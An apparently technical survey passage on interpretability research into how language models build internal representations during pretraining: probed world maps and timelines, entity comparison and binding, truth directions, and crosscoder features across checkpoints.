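A probe could also produce a map if the model represented only which country each place is in. In Gurnee and Tegmark's description, if the model has a separate feature for each country, the probe can learn to assign each feature the latitude and longitude of that country's center. The geometry would then come from the coordinates used to train the probe, not from the model.

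In one test, researchers trained probes on places from every country but one, then tested them on the omitted country. They scored each place by its proximity error, the share of all predicted points that lie closer to the true location than the place's own prediction does. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. In New York, leaving out a borough raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, which is close to guessing. Leaving out a century of historical figures barely changed the error (0.115 versus 0.119).

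The probes usually put a country left out of their training data in the right direction from the centre of the map, but not at the right distance. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this weak evidence that the model itself represents space. Broader features, such as one for western Europe, could produce the same result.

Barenholtz's reanalysis of the same data found that predicting each place's position as the average for its true country gives an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, compared with 0.88 for both from the probe on Llama-2-7B. Within countries, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the true positions was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude.

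These correlations are low partly because the probe's task mostly rewards separating countries from each other. When Barenholtz removed all linear information about countries from the activations and trained a new probe on the rest, the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. Llama-2 therefore represents more local detail than the world map shows.

The timeline is coarser. Because the dataset spans nearly 3,000 years, knowing only the century of each person's death gives an $R^2$ of almost 1. The probe on Llama-2-7B reached 0.78, with a median error of 95 years. Among people who died in the same century, its predictions were almost unrelated to the true order of the deaths, with a correlation of 0.12.

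Barenholtz also left out whole continents. All the probes then did worse than guessing the average position, with an $R^2$ of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude in Llama-2-7B. This test is much harder than leaving out a country, because the probe no longer trains on neighbouring places. Without the Americas, it sees hardly any places in the western half of the globe and has to extrapolate. If positions follow waves, as in Karkada and colleagues' theory, a linear probe fitted to one part of the map could fail elsewhere even if the model's own map were accurate. Failure on a missing continent therefore rules out a simple linear grid, but the model could still have a map of another form.

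When Barenholtz left blocks of death years out of the probe's training data, Llama-2-7B scored 0.19 and Pythia-2.8B scored 0.11, while the word vectors scored below zero. The models' timelines therefore extend slightly beyond the periods used to train the probe, unlike those of the word vectors.

Much of the models' advantage over word vectors comes from working out which place or person a name refers to. Barenholtz tested another type of static vector, which represents a Wikipedia article instead of a word, so places with the same name have different vectors. On the places that had them, these vectors reached an $R^2$ of 0.79 for both coordinates, about the same as Pythia-2.8B. But their median error was 2,448 kilometres, compared with 1,192 for Pythia and 758 for Llama-2-7B. A few very large errors can dominate $R^2$, so two maps with the same score may differ considerably in how accurately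 they locate a typical town.

### The untrained-network objection

After the first reports of world maps in Llama-2, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) argued in *Position* that such findings are unsurprising and weak evidence about a model's intelligence. To show that a probe can recover a map from an untrained neural network, they used places from Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset in the ten countries with the highest-ranked football teams. They gave a small network with random weights the places' coordinates with some noise added, the other information in the dataset and many random numbers. A ridge regression on the network's activations recovered a rough map.

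However, the coordinates were already in the input. The noise in them was typically no more than about 5 degrees, which is small compared with the distance between Argentina and France. A random network mixes its inputs but doesn't necessarily destroy the information in them, so the probe could recover the coordinates. This shows that a network can have a map in its activations without having learned it, but not that an untrained language model would produce a map from names alone, because a name like "Lyon" doesn't contain a latitude.

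Some names do contain clues to location, however. About a quarter of the names in the world dataset came with a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". A probe on a random network could learn that names with "Iowa" belong in the American Midwest. Comparing trained models with the untrained baseline from the first section controls for such clues. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) made this comparison for two kinds of geometric relation in eight language models. On a score from 0 to 1, pretraining added 0.17 to 0.22 for one kind but only 0.04 to 0.05 for the other. Probes on random networks already scored nearly 0.7 on that second kind. How much a probe can learn without pretraining therefore depends on the property, so researchers need to measure it each time.

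Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, scattered 1,024 places over an imaginary area of 100 by 100 kilometres and numbered them, so that their names gave no clues to their locations. Before the model had trained on any text about these places, a probe for their coordinates found no map, with an $R^2$ of −0.01 in one direction and −0.10 in the other.

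### Whether models use their maps

Controls and held-out regions can show where the information comes from and what form it takes, but to test whether the model uses it, researchers change the representation and observe the output. Gurnee and Tegmark found a single neuron in Llama-2-7B whose activity correlated with the release dates of songs, films and books (0.77). In all three examples they tested, fixing this neuron at different values changed which decade the model predicted after prompts of the form "[title] by [creator] was written in 19". Switching off a neuron that responded to location made the model worse at predicting "Europe" after phrases like "one of the oldest cities in".

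Chen and colleagues edited the activations for city names so that a probe would place the cities closer to their true coordinates. This made the model better at naming a city's country, and edits in the wrong direction made it worse. The model evidently uses something that the probe detects. But country membership explains nearly all the variation in coordinates. Moving a city towards its true position probably also strengthens the information about its country, so the result doesn't show that the model calculates with positions.

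IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, describes research showing that models represent days and months as circles, which they use to calculate answers to questions that involve counting forward in the calendar. These circles aren't necessarily continuous. In *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), points between the seven weekdays didn't appear to correspond to meaningful intermediate values.

The most complete causal evidence comes from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), which describes transformers trained only on turn-by-turn routes through Manhattan. The transformers were good at finding routes, but the street map reconstructed from their outputs looked little like the real one, so the researchers concluded that the models' internal maps were incoherent.

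Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside one of these models. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections from its activations with at least 90% accuracy. They then edited the taxi's position in the activations to put it next to its destination, and checked whether the model's next turn would reach the destination from there. It did in at least one test case for 99.3% of the intersections they could test.

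The model also represents the direction of the destination. Removing this "goal compass" left its turns legal but made it much worse at reaching distant destinations. Most of the illegal turns came from interference, because the model packs thousands of intersections into a small part of its activation space and can confuse one with another on long and unusual routes. A model can therefore have a good map and still make mistakes that suggest it has none. Ordinary language models learn from far more varied text, and no one has yet tested their maps of real places as thoroughly.

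### When maps form during training

Gurnee and Tegmark suggested in 2023 that checkpoints could show whether a model organizes separate features, such as being in France, into a coherent geometry suddenly or gradually. No published study yet appears to have probed for coordinates or dates across the checkpoints of a model trained on natural text. Nobody can yet say when such a map first appears, how fast it improves or when it stops improving.

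Comparing finished models doesn't answer these questions. Llama-2 has better maps than Pythia, and Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because it trained on 2 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. But the two families also differ in size, training text and tokenizer. The improvement with size that Godey and colleagues found also comes from comparing different models rather than following one through training.

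The closest evidence from natural text is about word categories. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probed the table of output vectors that Pythia-160M uses to score each token. All 35 categories tested became readable between steps 128 and 1,000 (about 0.3 to 2.1 billion tokens). Since simple word statistics contain a rough map, the broad outlines of geography might appear about as early. The positions of rarely mentioned towns would probably take longer, but neither idea has been tested.

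Controlled experiments show that a map can form during training from purely local information. Xia and colleagues continued the pretraining of a 500-million-parameter Qwen model on sentences that gave the distance and direction between pairs of invented places, but no coordinates. Afterwards, a nonlinear probe located places it hadn't trained on with an $R^2$ of 1.00 and an average error of 1.2 kilometres instead of 39. When the model trained on only 40% of the pairs, the average error was 2.1 kilometres.

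The map also helped when the team then trained the model on routes between some of the places and asked for routes between others. Its routes started an average of 5 kilometres from the right place, compared with 49 for a model trained only on routes. Neither model produced an exactly correct shortest path. Xia and colleagues measured the map before and after training, so their results don't show when it formed. Ordinary text also rarely gives such exact distances and directions.

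Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tracked a map as it formed in small transformers trained to answer geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, identified only by codes such as "c_1234". In the run that asked about angles, the loss first plateaued while nearby cities clustered together in the model's representations. The map then formed as the loss fell, and the probe's fit began to rise slightly before the model's answers improved. The representation was largely fixed after about the first 15% of training, but accuracy kept rising, so the model evidently needed much longer to learn to use the map than to form it.

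The form of the map depended on the kinds of questions used in training. Training on distances produced thread-like shapes, while training on angles produced a surface. Models trained on two or three kinds of question developed more similar representations, even when they shared no kind of question. A model trained on all seven kinds arranged the cities in a recognizable world map, visible without a probe. Natural text also describes the same places in many ways, which may help explain why quite different language models contain readable maps.

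A model that has formed a map doesn't automatically fit new places into it. Park added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and trained the seven-question model further on one kind of question about them. After training on distances, the model could use the new cities only in distance questions, but after training on angles, it could also use them to a significant degree in the other kinds of question. A model that learns a place through one kind of question may therefore be unable to use it in others, much as it may be unable to use a fact outside the wording in which it learned it.

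In Park's experiment, the positions settled well before the answers stopped improving. In the Manhattan model, however, Beckmann and colleagues found that the representations of legal turns and of the direction to the destination matured before the representation of the taxi's exact location. The tasks differ, though, because Park's cities never move, while the Manhattan model has to update the taxi's position after every turn.

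## How models come to represent and compare entities

Language models need two kinds of information about entities (people, places and things). One is stable attributes, such as Brazil's area, which a model can store in its parameters. The other depends on the context, such as who is holding the umbrella in a story, so the model has to work it out in its activations each time. Separate experiments have tracked how models learn to represent each kind during pretraining.

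### Three ways to choose the larger country

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests how models compare stored attributes, using questions like "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" Brazil covers 8.51 million square kilometres and France only 552,000, but France appears 211.5 million times in OLMo-2's pretraining text and Brazil 67.3 million times. A model that always picks the more familiar country, or the country named first, answers "France". Only a model that compares areas, or something closely related to them, answers "Brazil".

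To find out which strategy a model was using, the team fitted a logistic regression at each checkpoint. It predicts which entity the model chooses, whether or not the choice is correct:

$$P(\text{model chooses } e_1) = \sigma\left(w_0 + w_f \log\frac{n_t(e_1)}{n_t(e_2)} + w_v \log\frac{v(e_1)}{v(e_2)}\right)$$

Here $e_1$ is the first entity in the question, $n_t$ counts an entity's mentions in the training text up to step $t$, $v$ is the true value, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. For France and Brazil, the logarithm is 1.1 for mentions and −2.7 for area, so mentions favor France and area favors Brazil. Swapping the two names flips both signs but leaves $w_0$ unchanged. Because the researchers asked about every pair in both orders, $w_0$ captures a preference for the entity named first or the one named second.

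They then removed one feature at a time and recorded how much less accurately the regression predicted the model's choices, which they call the drop-one accuracy. If the full regression predicts 85% of the choices but only 65% without the mention counts, the drop-one accuracy of frequency is 20 points. The feature with the largest drop defines the model's current phase.

This measure can understate the importance of features that overlap. Larger countries tend to be mentioned more often (the correlation between log area and log frequency is 0.62), so when either feature is missing, the other can partly replace it. The overlap also makes the more familiar name a reasonable guess for the larger country.

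### How the training data shape the phases

The first experiments used models with 163 million parameters, which trained twice on about 1 billion tokens. Models this small didn't learn the task from natural text alone, so the researchers replaced a small share of the text with artificial sentences such as "By total area, among the two countries France and Brazil, the larger country is Brazil."

| Share of artificial sentences | Frequency | Position | True value |
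|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Peaks at step 200 | Dominates until the end | Never matters |
| 0.01% | Peaks at step 200 | Dominates until the end | Never matters |
| 0.1% | Peaks at step 200 | Dominates for a while | Matters from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | Peaks at step 200 | No such phase | Matters within 1,000 steps |

The amount of task data hardly affected the frequency phase, but it determined whether the model ever moved beyond relying on position. At 0.01%, the artificial text comes to about 100,000 tokens per pass, or roughly 5,000 sentences for 23,220 possible pairs of countries.

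To check whether the model had memorized pairs, Chan and colleagues withheld a fifth of the pairs from the artificial sentences in a run with 1% task data. The countries' true areas came to predict the model's choices on these pairs about as well as on the others. However, the sentences state only which country is larger, so a model could use them to rank countries without storing any areas. The small models therefore learned something that generalizes to new pairs, but they may not be retrieving and comparing two numbers.

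The team also varied how evenly the text mentions countries, keeping the artificial sentences at 0.1%. The most common country appeared about 6,800 times as often as the rarest in the natural mixture, but only 11 times as often in the most even one. Evening out the natural text greatly weakened the frequency phase. When both the natural and the artificial text were even, the phase nearly disappeared, and true value began to matter earliest. In the biography experiments, by contrast, moderate skew had helped by shortening the plateau.

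Comparisons of GDP gave the same result as comparisons of area. For people's birth years, the strength of the frequency phase depended instead on the artificial sentences, perhaps because natural text rarely mentions most people. Selecting text that mentions entities about equally often also changes its topics, so frequency may not explain the whole effect.

### The same phases in OLMo-2

Chan and colleagues then applied the regression to 26 checkpoints from each of four OLMo-2 models, which had trained without the artificial sentences. When comparing countries by area, all four relied first on frequency and later on position. True value began to matter after about 400 billion tokens in the 32-billion-parameter model and after about 1 trillion in the 13-billion-parameter model. It never mattered in the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models, although they trained on about 4 trillion tokens.

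Accuracy alone gives a misleading picture of this sequence. The smallest model answered 67% of the area questions correctly after 5 billion tokens, its best score of the run, but only 44% after 693 billion. It did better early on because it chose the more familiar country, which tends to be the larger one. Every pair appears in both orders, so always choosing by position would score exactly 50%. Something else must also have favoured smaller countries at the later checkpoint to bring the score below that.

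The timings for the larger models are approximate. The 13-billion-parameter model was right 72% of the time at 504 billion tokens, 62% at 697 billion and 68% at 1 trillion. The largest model improved more clearly, from 60% at 202 billion tokens to 73% at 403 billion and 85% at the end of training.

The researchers tested the 32-billion-parameter model on nine comparisons, including the populations of US states and the release years of films. They asked each question in both directions (larger and smaller, for example). At the earliest checkpoint, after 9 billion tokens, frequency was the dominant feature in 15 of the 18 versions. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller value, where the more familiar name is usually wrong, so the early preference for familiar names can't come from partial knowledge of the answers.

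The position phase was just as visible in some tasks. After 84 billion tokens, when asked which of two people was born more recently, the model chose whichever name came second, in both orders, for 72.5% of pairs. The model skipped a phase in some tasks, but the phases that appeared mostly came in the same order.

In the small models, the team changed the data and observed the effect, but some of the text was artificial. The OLMo-2 evidence comes from natural text but is correlational, so it doesn't show that uneven frequencies caused the first phase at that scale. The regression also describes only the model's choices, so when a model fails, it can't distinguish between not having stored the areas and being unable to compare them.

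### Binding an attribute to an entity in the text

Binding, or keeping track of which attribute belongs to which entity, is the basic skill for handling information that holds only in the current text. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes binding as a prerequisite for entity tracking, which also requires updating the attribute when the text reports a change.

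Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tracked binding across the Pythia checkpoints. In the main tests, each prompt paired six entities with randomly chosen one-word tasks, followed by unrelated words and a question about one entity's task. They used a linear probe to predict the right task from middle-layer activations at the last token of the question. A probe that could detect only which six tasks were in the prompt would be right a sixth of the time (0.167).

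In the models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy rose above this baseline during pretraining and ended between 0.65 and 0.71. In the models with 160 and 410 million parameters, it did not rise significantly and ended near the baseline. The study left out the 2.8-billion-parameter model because some of its checkpoints contained duplicate parameters.

The same paper has results for OLMo-2, but Ravulapalli and Chadha call them descriptive only. The code that produced them is missing from the release, so readers can't check how the prompts were built or which layers the probes used. The recorded scores rise with training in the 1- and 13-billion-parameter models. They show no trend in the 7-billion-parameter model, but its six checkpoints stop at 34 billion tokens.

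The probe recovers the pairing as the prompt first states it. In another task, where objects move between boxes, probes recovered the original statement 54% to 87% of the time, but the updated state only 0% to 29% of the time. High probe scores on binding are therefore not evidence that a model tracks changes.

Behavioural tests and probes can give different results for the same model. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, tested fully trained models on short stories in which characters move objects between places. Pythia's accuracy rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. It reached human level at 410 million, where the probe had found almost no binding. People scored 79.3% when choosing between given answers. The stories involved at most four objects, and some had only one,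 while the binding prompts had six arbitrary pairs followed by distracting words. The probe also read only one middle layer. The two results are therefore compatible, but they show that the size at which the skill appears depends heavily on the test.

### When the probe is right and the model is wrong

The probe is often more accurate than the model. In a second version of the experiment, with the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, probe accuracy rose from 0.26 to 0.97 over training, while the model's accuracy reached only 0.61. At the last checkpoint, the probe recovered the right task in 95% of the cases the model got wrong.

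Decodable state and correct output showed no detectable difference in when they began to improve, and the probe was already above its baseline at the first checkpoint, so the probe's signal did not necessarily appear first. The two curves differed in how fast they rose and how high they ended.

The gap also does not prove that the model loses the information before it answers. Suppose a model always scores one answer 0, and scores the other −1 when it is right and −2 when it is wrong. The model always picks the first answer, but a decoder could still find the right one from the scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha therefore compared a decoder that used the final activations with one that used only the model's scores for the possible answers. They found no significant difference on the errors of the last checkpoint. But the two decoders were right only 14% and 18% of the time, close to the one-in-six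 baseline, so the test had little chance of detecting a difference.

They also tried to repair the errors by pushing the activations towards a particular answer and letting the remaining layers run. The push was half the length of the original activation vector. It pointed towards the right answer in one version, towards the probe's prediction in another, and in a random direction in a control.

| Step (Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters) | Errors | Repaired, right answer | Repaired, probe's answer | Repaired, random |
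|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

By step 8,000, a push towards the right answer repaired 80% of the errors, so the later layers could use the correct binding if the signal was strong enough. Pushing towards the probe's prediction became useful only later. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, both kinds of repair improved more gradually. The layer used for the push changed between checkpoints, and a push this large may not resemble anything the model does on its own.

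### From names to order of mention

When a text states several facts, a model could find the relevant one by the name in the question or by the fact's position in the list, as people do with "the former" and "the latter". Zhou (2026) found in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* that fully trained models rely heavily on position.

Take the text "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." Zhou recorded the activations $h$ at the end of a question, just before the model answers, and proposed that

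$$h(C, q) = c_C + a_p + \varepsilon$$

where $c_C$ depends on the text $C$, $a_p$ is an "address" for the fact in place $p$ that all texts share, and $\varepsilon$ is a small remainder. Changing the question $q$ from Alice to Bob then shifts the activations by $a_2 - a_1$. If the text mentions Bob first, the same change of question shifts them by $a_1 - a_2$, the exact opposite. If the model represented the question by the person's name instead, the shift would be the same in both texts. The cosine between the two shifts is therefore near −1 for order of mention and near 1 for names.

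Zhou tested whether models use these addresses by averaging the shift over many lists and adding it to a question about a new list of four facts. In Qwen2.5-7B, this redirected the answer to the intended fact 84% of the time, even though the names and foods were new. Random shifts of the same length almost never did. The effect was weaker in ordinary paragraphs, at 44.5%, and in some other models.

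Zhou repeated the tests on ten versions of OLMo-2-7B. Nine are checkpoints from the main stage of pretraining, from 5 billion to 3.9 trillion tokens, and the tenth is the released model, which was trained for a further stage. The table shows seven of the ten versions. "Explained by order" is the share of the variation between questions that the addresses account for, in the layer where that share is highest. The last three columns, from layer 16, give the percentage of answers that matched the intended fact after adding the averaged shift, a random shift, or the exact shift for that list.

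| Tokens | Correct without changes | Cosine, order reversed | Explained by order | Averaged shift | Random shift | Exact shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5B | 1.3% | 0.98 | 0.00 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 17B | 24.9% | 0.25 | 0.29 | 16.3% | 16.0% | 16.7% |
| 42B | 50.0% | −0.61 | 0.52 | 25.1% | 14.6% | 31.5% |
| 210B | 67.4% | −0.74 | 0.74 | 50.1% | 9.3% | 56.8% |
| 839B | 86.1% | −0.56 | 0.62 | 21.7% | 4.6% | 29.7% |
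| 3.9T | 89.2% | −0.59 | 0.66 | 14.6% | 2.5% | 24.3% |
| Released | 92.4% | −0.78 | 0.71 | 33.1% | 1.8% | 61.8% |

At 5 billion tokens, the model organized questions by name. By 42 billion, it had switched to order of mention. Some of the new organization was present at 17 billion tokens, when the model's answers were no better than guesses among the four facts. Adding the averaged shift had no effect at 17 billion tokens, some effect at 42 billion, and a large effect at 210 billion.

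The timing of use is less certain than the timing of the switch, because layer 16 was the best place to intervene in the released model but not at every checkpoint. This also caused the later decline in the table. The exact shift also lost much of its effect at layer 16, but the model hadn't lost the skill, since its unedited answers kept improving.

The division of work between layers settled last. In the released model, some layers hold an address that transfers between texts. In later layers, the address transfers only if the whole activation vector is copied, and in the last layers, the vector carries the content of the answer. All three stages first appeared together at 839 billion training tokens, but only the released model had them in one unbroken sequence.

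Models also use cues other than order of mention. According to *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), they rely mainly on position for items near the beginning and end of a list, and mainly on other mechanisms, including one based on the words themselves, for items in the middle.

### How a direction for truth forms

Once a model has stored facts, it can also compare statements in the text with them. Linear probes on a model's activations can often separate true statements from false ones along a "truth direction". In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) proposed that this direction forms because false statements tend to appear together. In a set of annotated news articles, two events from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that detects one false statement can therefore make better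 predictions by assigning more probability to other false statements.

They tested the idea with artificial sequences of a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. Both attributes were correct with probability $\rho$, and otherwise both were random. "True" here means only that the attribute is the one that usually goes with the subject in the training data. When there are many possible attributes, knowing whether the first pair is true lowers the loss on the second attribute by

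$$H(\rho) = -\rho \ln \rho - (1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)$$

With $\rho = 0.99$, the value in the main experiment, this is 0.056. Memorizing the facts lowers the loss on the same attribute by about 6, since there were 512 possible attributes and $\ln 512 = 6.24$. The incentive to store the facts is thus about a hundred times the incentive to represent truth.

The order of learning fits this difference. A model with one attention layer memorized the facts within 1,000 batches, but a probe could separate true from false sequences only after about 7,500. Around the same time, the model became less confident in the usual attribute after a false statement. Higher values of $\rho$, which shrink the incentive further, delayed the change. Small transformers trained on simple factual statements in English also memorized first and separated true from false later.

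The mechanism in the simplest version is a comparison. Suppose the subject is France. The model adds a vector for the attribute it expects, Paris, and subtracts one for the attribute in the text. It does the same in the other direction, adding the subject that usually goes with the attribute and subtracting the actual one. With equal weights, the result is

$$(\text{Paris} - \text{attribute in the text}) + (\text{its usual subject} - \text{France})$$

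If the text contains "Paris", the vectors all cancel. If it contains "Rome", the vectors for Paris minus Rome and Italy minus France remain. Normalization then rescales the total to a fixed length. After a true statement, less remains from the first fact, so the prediction for the second fact makes up more of the total and becomes more confident. This comparison can't work until the model has memorized which attribute to expect.

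The evidence from ordinary pretraining is weaker. In an appendix, Ravfogel and colleagues tested checkpoints of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia on facts that followed either true or false statements. The entropy gap in the table is how much more uncertain the model is after false statements than after true ones. The probe score (AUC) is the chance that a probe ranks a random true context above a random false one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

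| Step | Facts recalled | Entropy gap | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 5,000 | 43.5% | 0.217 | 0.65 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.83 |

The probe hardly lags behind recall. By step 20,000, recall had reached 75% of its final level, and the probe had made 77% of its final gain over guessing. The entropy gap was somewhat behind, at 69%. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the pattern as resembling the two phases, with a more gradual second phase that overlaps the first. They suggest that continual exposure to new facts may blur the phases, but the data don't show a separate late stage. They also found no sign that normalization creates the truth direction in Pythia, so a large model may compute it in another way.

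Fully trained models appear to use a direction in their activations that separates true from false. In Llama-3-8B, the right answer to a question was less than a quarter as likely after two false statements as after two true ones. Shifting the activations towards "true" generally made the right answer more likely again.

### Shortcuts, signals and their use

In several of these cases, the model had a usable signal before it used that signal well. OLMo-2-7B had begun to organize questions by order of mention while it was still guessing, and probes of Pythia found the correct bindings in most of the cases it answered wrongly. Models also used simpler strategies first, choosing entities by frequency and position before they compared values, and organizing questions by name before they organized them by order.

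Li and Webb (2026) produced a similar sequence on purpose in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* They trained transformers to continue patterns such as ABA or ABB with arbitrary tokens, then edited the activations to swap the roles of A and B. If a model represents the pattern abstractly, the edit should flip its answer. Models trained on two patterns with a vocabulary of 100 tokens solved new examples, but the edit flipped only 5% of their answers. Training on ten patterns raised this to 95%. Models with the small vocabulary also developed the abstract representation if training continued long after they had solved the task. A model can therefore learn a shortcut first because it is enough for the training data, and more varied data can make the shortcut less useful.

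Models can return to a shortcut after they have stopped using it. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, gave Olmo 3 checkpoints arithmetic problems whose answers were 1, 2, 3, followed by a problem whose answer broke the pattern. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 81% at 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% at 2.19 trillion and 82% at 2.21 trillion. Scores also jumped back and forth on surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury is longer than its year, while scores on standard tests stayed steady.

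The same instability affected knowledge about entities. Wen and colleagues gave the model about a hundred unremarkable facts about an unnamed historical figure. From 2 trillion training tokens onward, the model identified one such figure about 90% of the time. But its accuracy on further questions about them, such as who their doctor was, swung between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next.

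## Why abstract structure settles later than grammar

A model's test score can level off while its network keeps changing. After 4 billion tokens, just over 1% of its training, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model chooses the right verb form in over 90% of subject-verb agreement tests, and its score then stays roughly level. But some of the internal features that contribute to those answers at the end of training have almost no effect at 4 billion tokens. Part of a model's grammar therefore settles late too, and an explanation of the learning order must account for both this and the slow growth of factual recall.

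### Following a feature through training

A feature is a direction in a model's activations that responds to something recognizable, such as plural nouns. Researchers find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Training a separate one on each checkpoint gives dictionaries that don't match, so nobody can tell which feature in one corresponds to which in another. A crosscoder solves this problem by fitting one dictionary to several checkpoints at once. If $a_t(x)$ is the activation at token $x$ in checkpoint $t$, then

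$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t E_t\, a_t(x) + b\Big), \qquad \hat{a}_t(x) = D_t f(x) + b_t$$

The code $f(x)$ lists how active each feature is at that token, and the function $\sigma$ sets weak values to zero. All checkpoints share the code, but feature $i$ has a separate decoder direction $d_{t,i}$, a column of $D_t$, for each checkpoint. In its basic form, training minimizes

$$\sum_t \lVert a_t(x) - \hat{a}_t(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_t \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_{t,i} \rVert$$

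The second term penalizes every use of a feature. If a feature helps to reconstruct the activations only from step 1,000 onwards, the loss is lowest when its decoder directions at earlier checkpoints shrink almost to zero. The length of the direction, called the decoder norm, therefore measures how strongly the feature is present at each checkpoint.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) fitted crosscoders to a middle layer of two Pythia models (160 million and 6.9 billion parameters) at 32 checkpoints. To check whether a feature's decoder norm measures its strength, they trained linear probes to detect when the feature was active. Probes tended to make smaller errors when the norm was larger, with an average correlation of −0.87.

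Some features were already present in the random starting network and then faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, and reached full strength at very different times. Once formed, most lasted for nearly all the rest of training. They appeared in more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints, and a feature that formed at step 1,000 could appear in at most 21 of them, or 66%, because the early checkpoints were close together. The features' directions after step 1,000 were almost at right angles to those before it, and they kept rotating slowly.

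Features that peaked later tended to be more complex, but the relationship was weak. When another language model rated the complexity of 100 features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a rich theme across many contexts), the correlation between rating and time of peak strength was 0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation.

### From word fragments to grammatical categories

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, asked which features a model uses for agreement at different stages. They compared the 1-billion-parameter Pythia at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. For each feature, they estimated how much the model's preference for the right verb form would shrink if the feature were zero. This is the feature's indirect effect, $\text{IE}$. They then calculated how the effect is distributed over the three checkpoints:

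$$r_i^{c} = \frac{|\text{IE}_i^{c}|}{\sum_{c'} |\text{IE}_i^{c'}|}$$

A feature that matters equally at all three checkpoints scores 0.33 at each. The table gives five examples.

| What the feature responds to | 1B tokens | 4B | 286B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "scientists" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
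| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early on, the model relied heavily on detectors for particular words and fragments. Broader grammatical categories became more important later, and some gained most of their influence after accuracy levelled off. Most of the features that were important at 4 billion tokens were still important at 286 billion, so the model added features more than it replaced them. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo showed a similar trend over a longer period, up to 3 trillion tokens.

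Evidence from BLOOM, a multilingual model, depends less on how people describe a feature. Bayazit and colleagues counted how many of the ten most important agreement features each pair of languages shared. Accuracy was about the same at 55 billion and 341 billion tokens, but the overlap was clearly higher at 341 billion, especially among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. Hindi shared fewer features with the others, and most of the shared ones responded to punctuation or brackets.

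These results concern agreement and don't show that knowledge of facts consolidates in the same way. The feature descriptions involve some subjective judgement, and the indirect effects are estimates from gradients. The share of 0.99 for prepositions means that this feature hardly affected agreement until late in training, though the model may already have represented prepositions before then.

The output side of the network changes early as well. *Learning to Read Out* describes a crosscoder fitted to the output vectors that a model uses to score each token. In three sizes of Pythia, these vectors reorganized most between steps 512 and 1,600, around the time when Ge and colleagues' features began to form. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all Pythia models follow the same kind of schedule and their learning rate stops rising at step 1,430. In OLMo-2-7B, the greatest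 change came between steps 9,000 and 28,000, but it wasn't clearly distinguishable from chance. Most of that model's output features emerged late.

### Expansion and compression

A crosscoder follows single features. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many directions the activations use overall. They took the last-layer activation at the end of many texts and calculated how much of the total variance lies along each independent direction. If direction $i$ has a share $p_i$, the effective number of directions, known as RankMe, is

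$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Four directions with equal variance give a RankMe of 4. If one has 70% of the variance and the other three have 10% each, RankMe is 2.6. A second measure, $\alpha_{\text{ReQ}}$, describes how fast the variance declines across directions. It is the exponent in $\sigma_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$, where $\sigma_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th strongest direction. With an exponent of 1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and with an exponent of 2, it has a hundredth.

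In Pythia and OLMo models, these measures went through three phases while the loss fell steadily. During warm-up, when the learning rate was rising, the activations collapsed onto a few directions and the models produced repetitive text. In the entropy-seeking phase, RankMe rose by a factor of two to three. In the compression-seeking phase, RankMe fell again as variance gathered in the strongest directions. Late in training, OLMo-2-7B showed signs of further expansion and compression.

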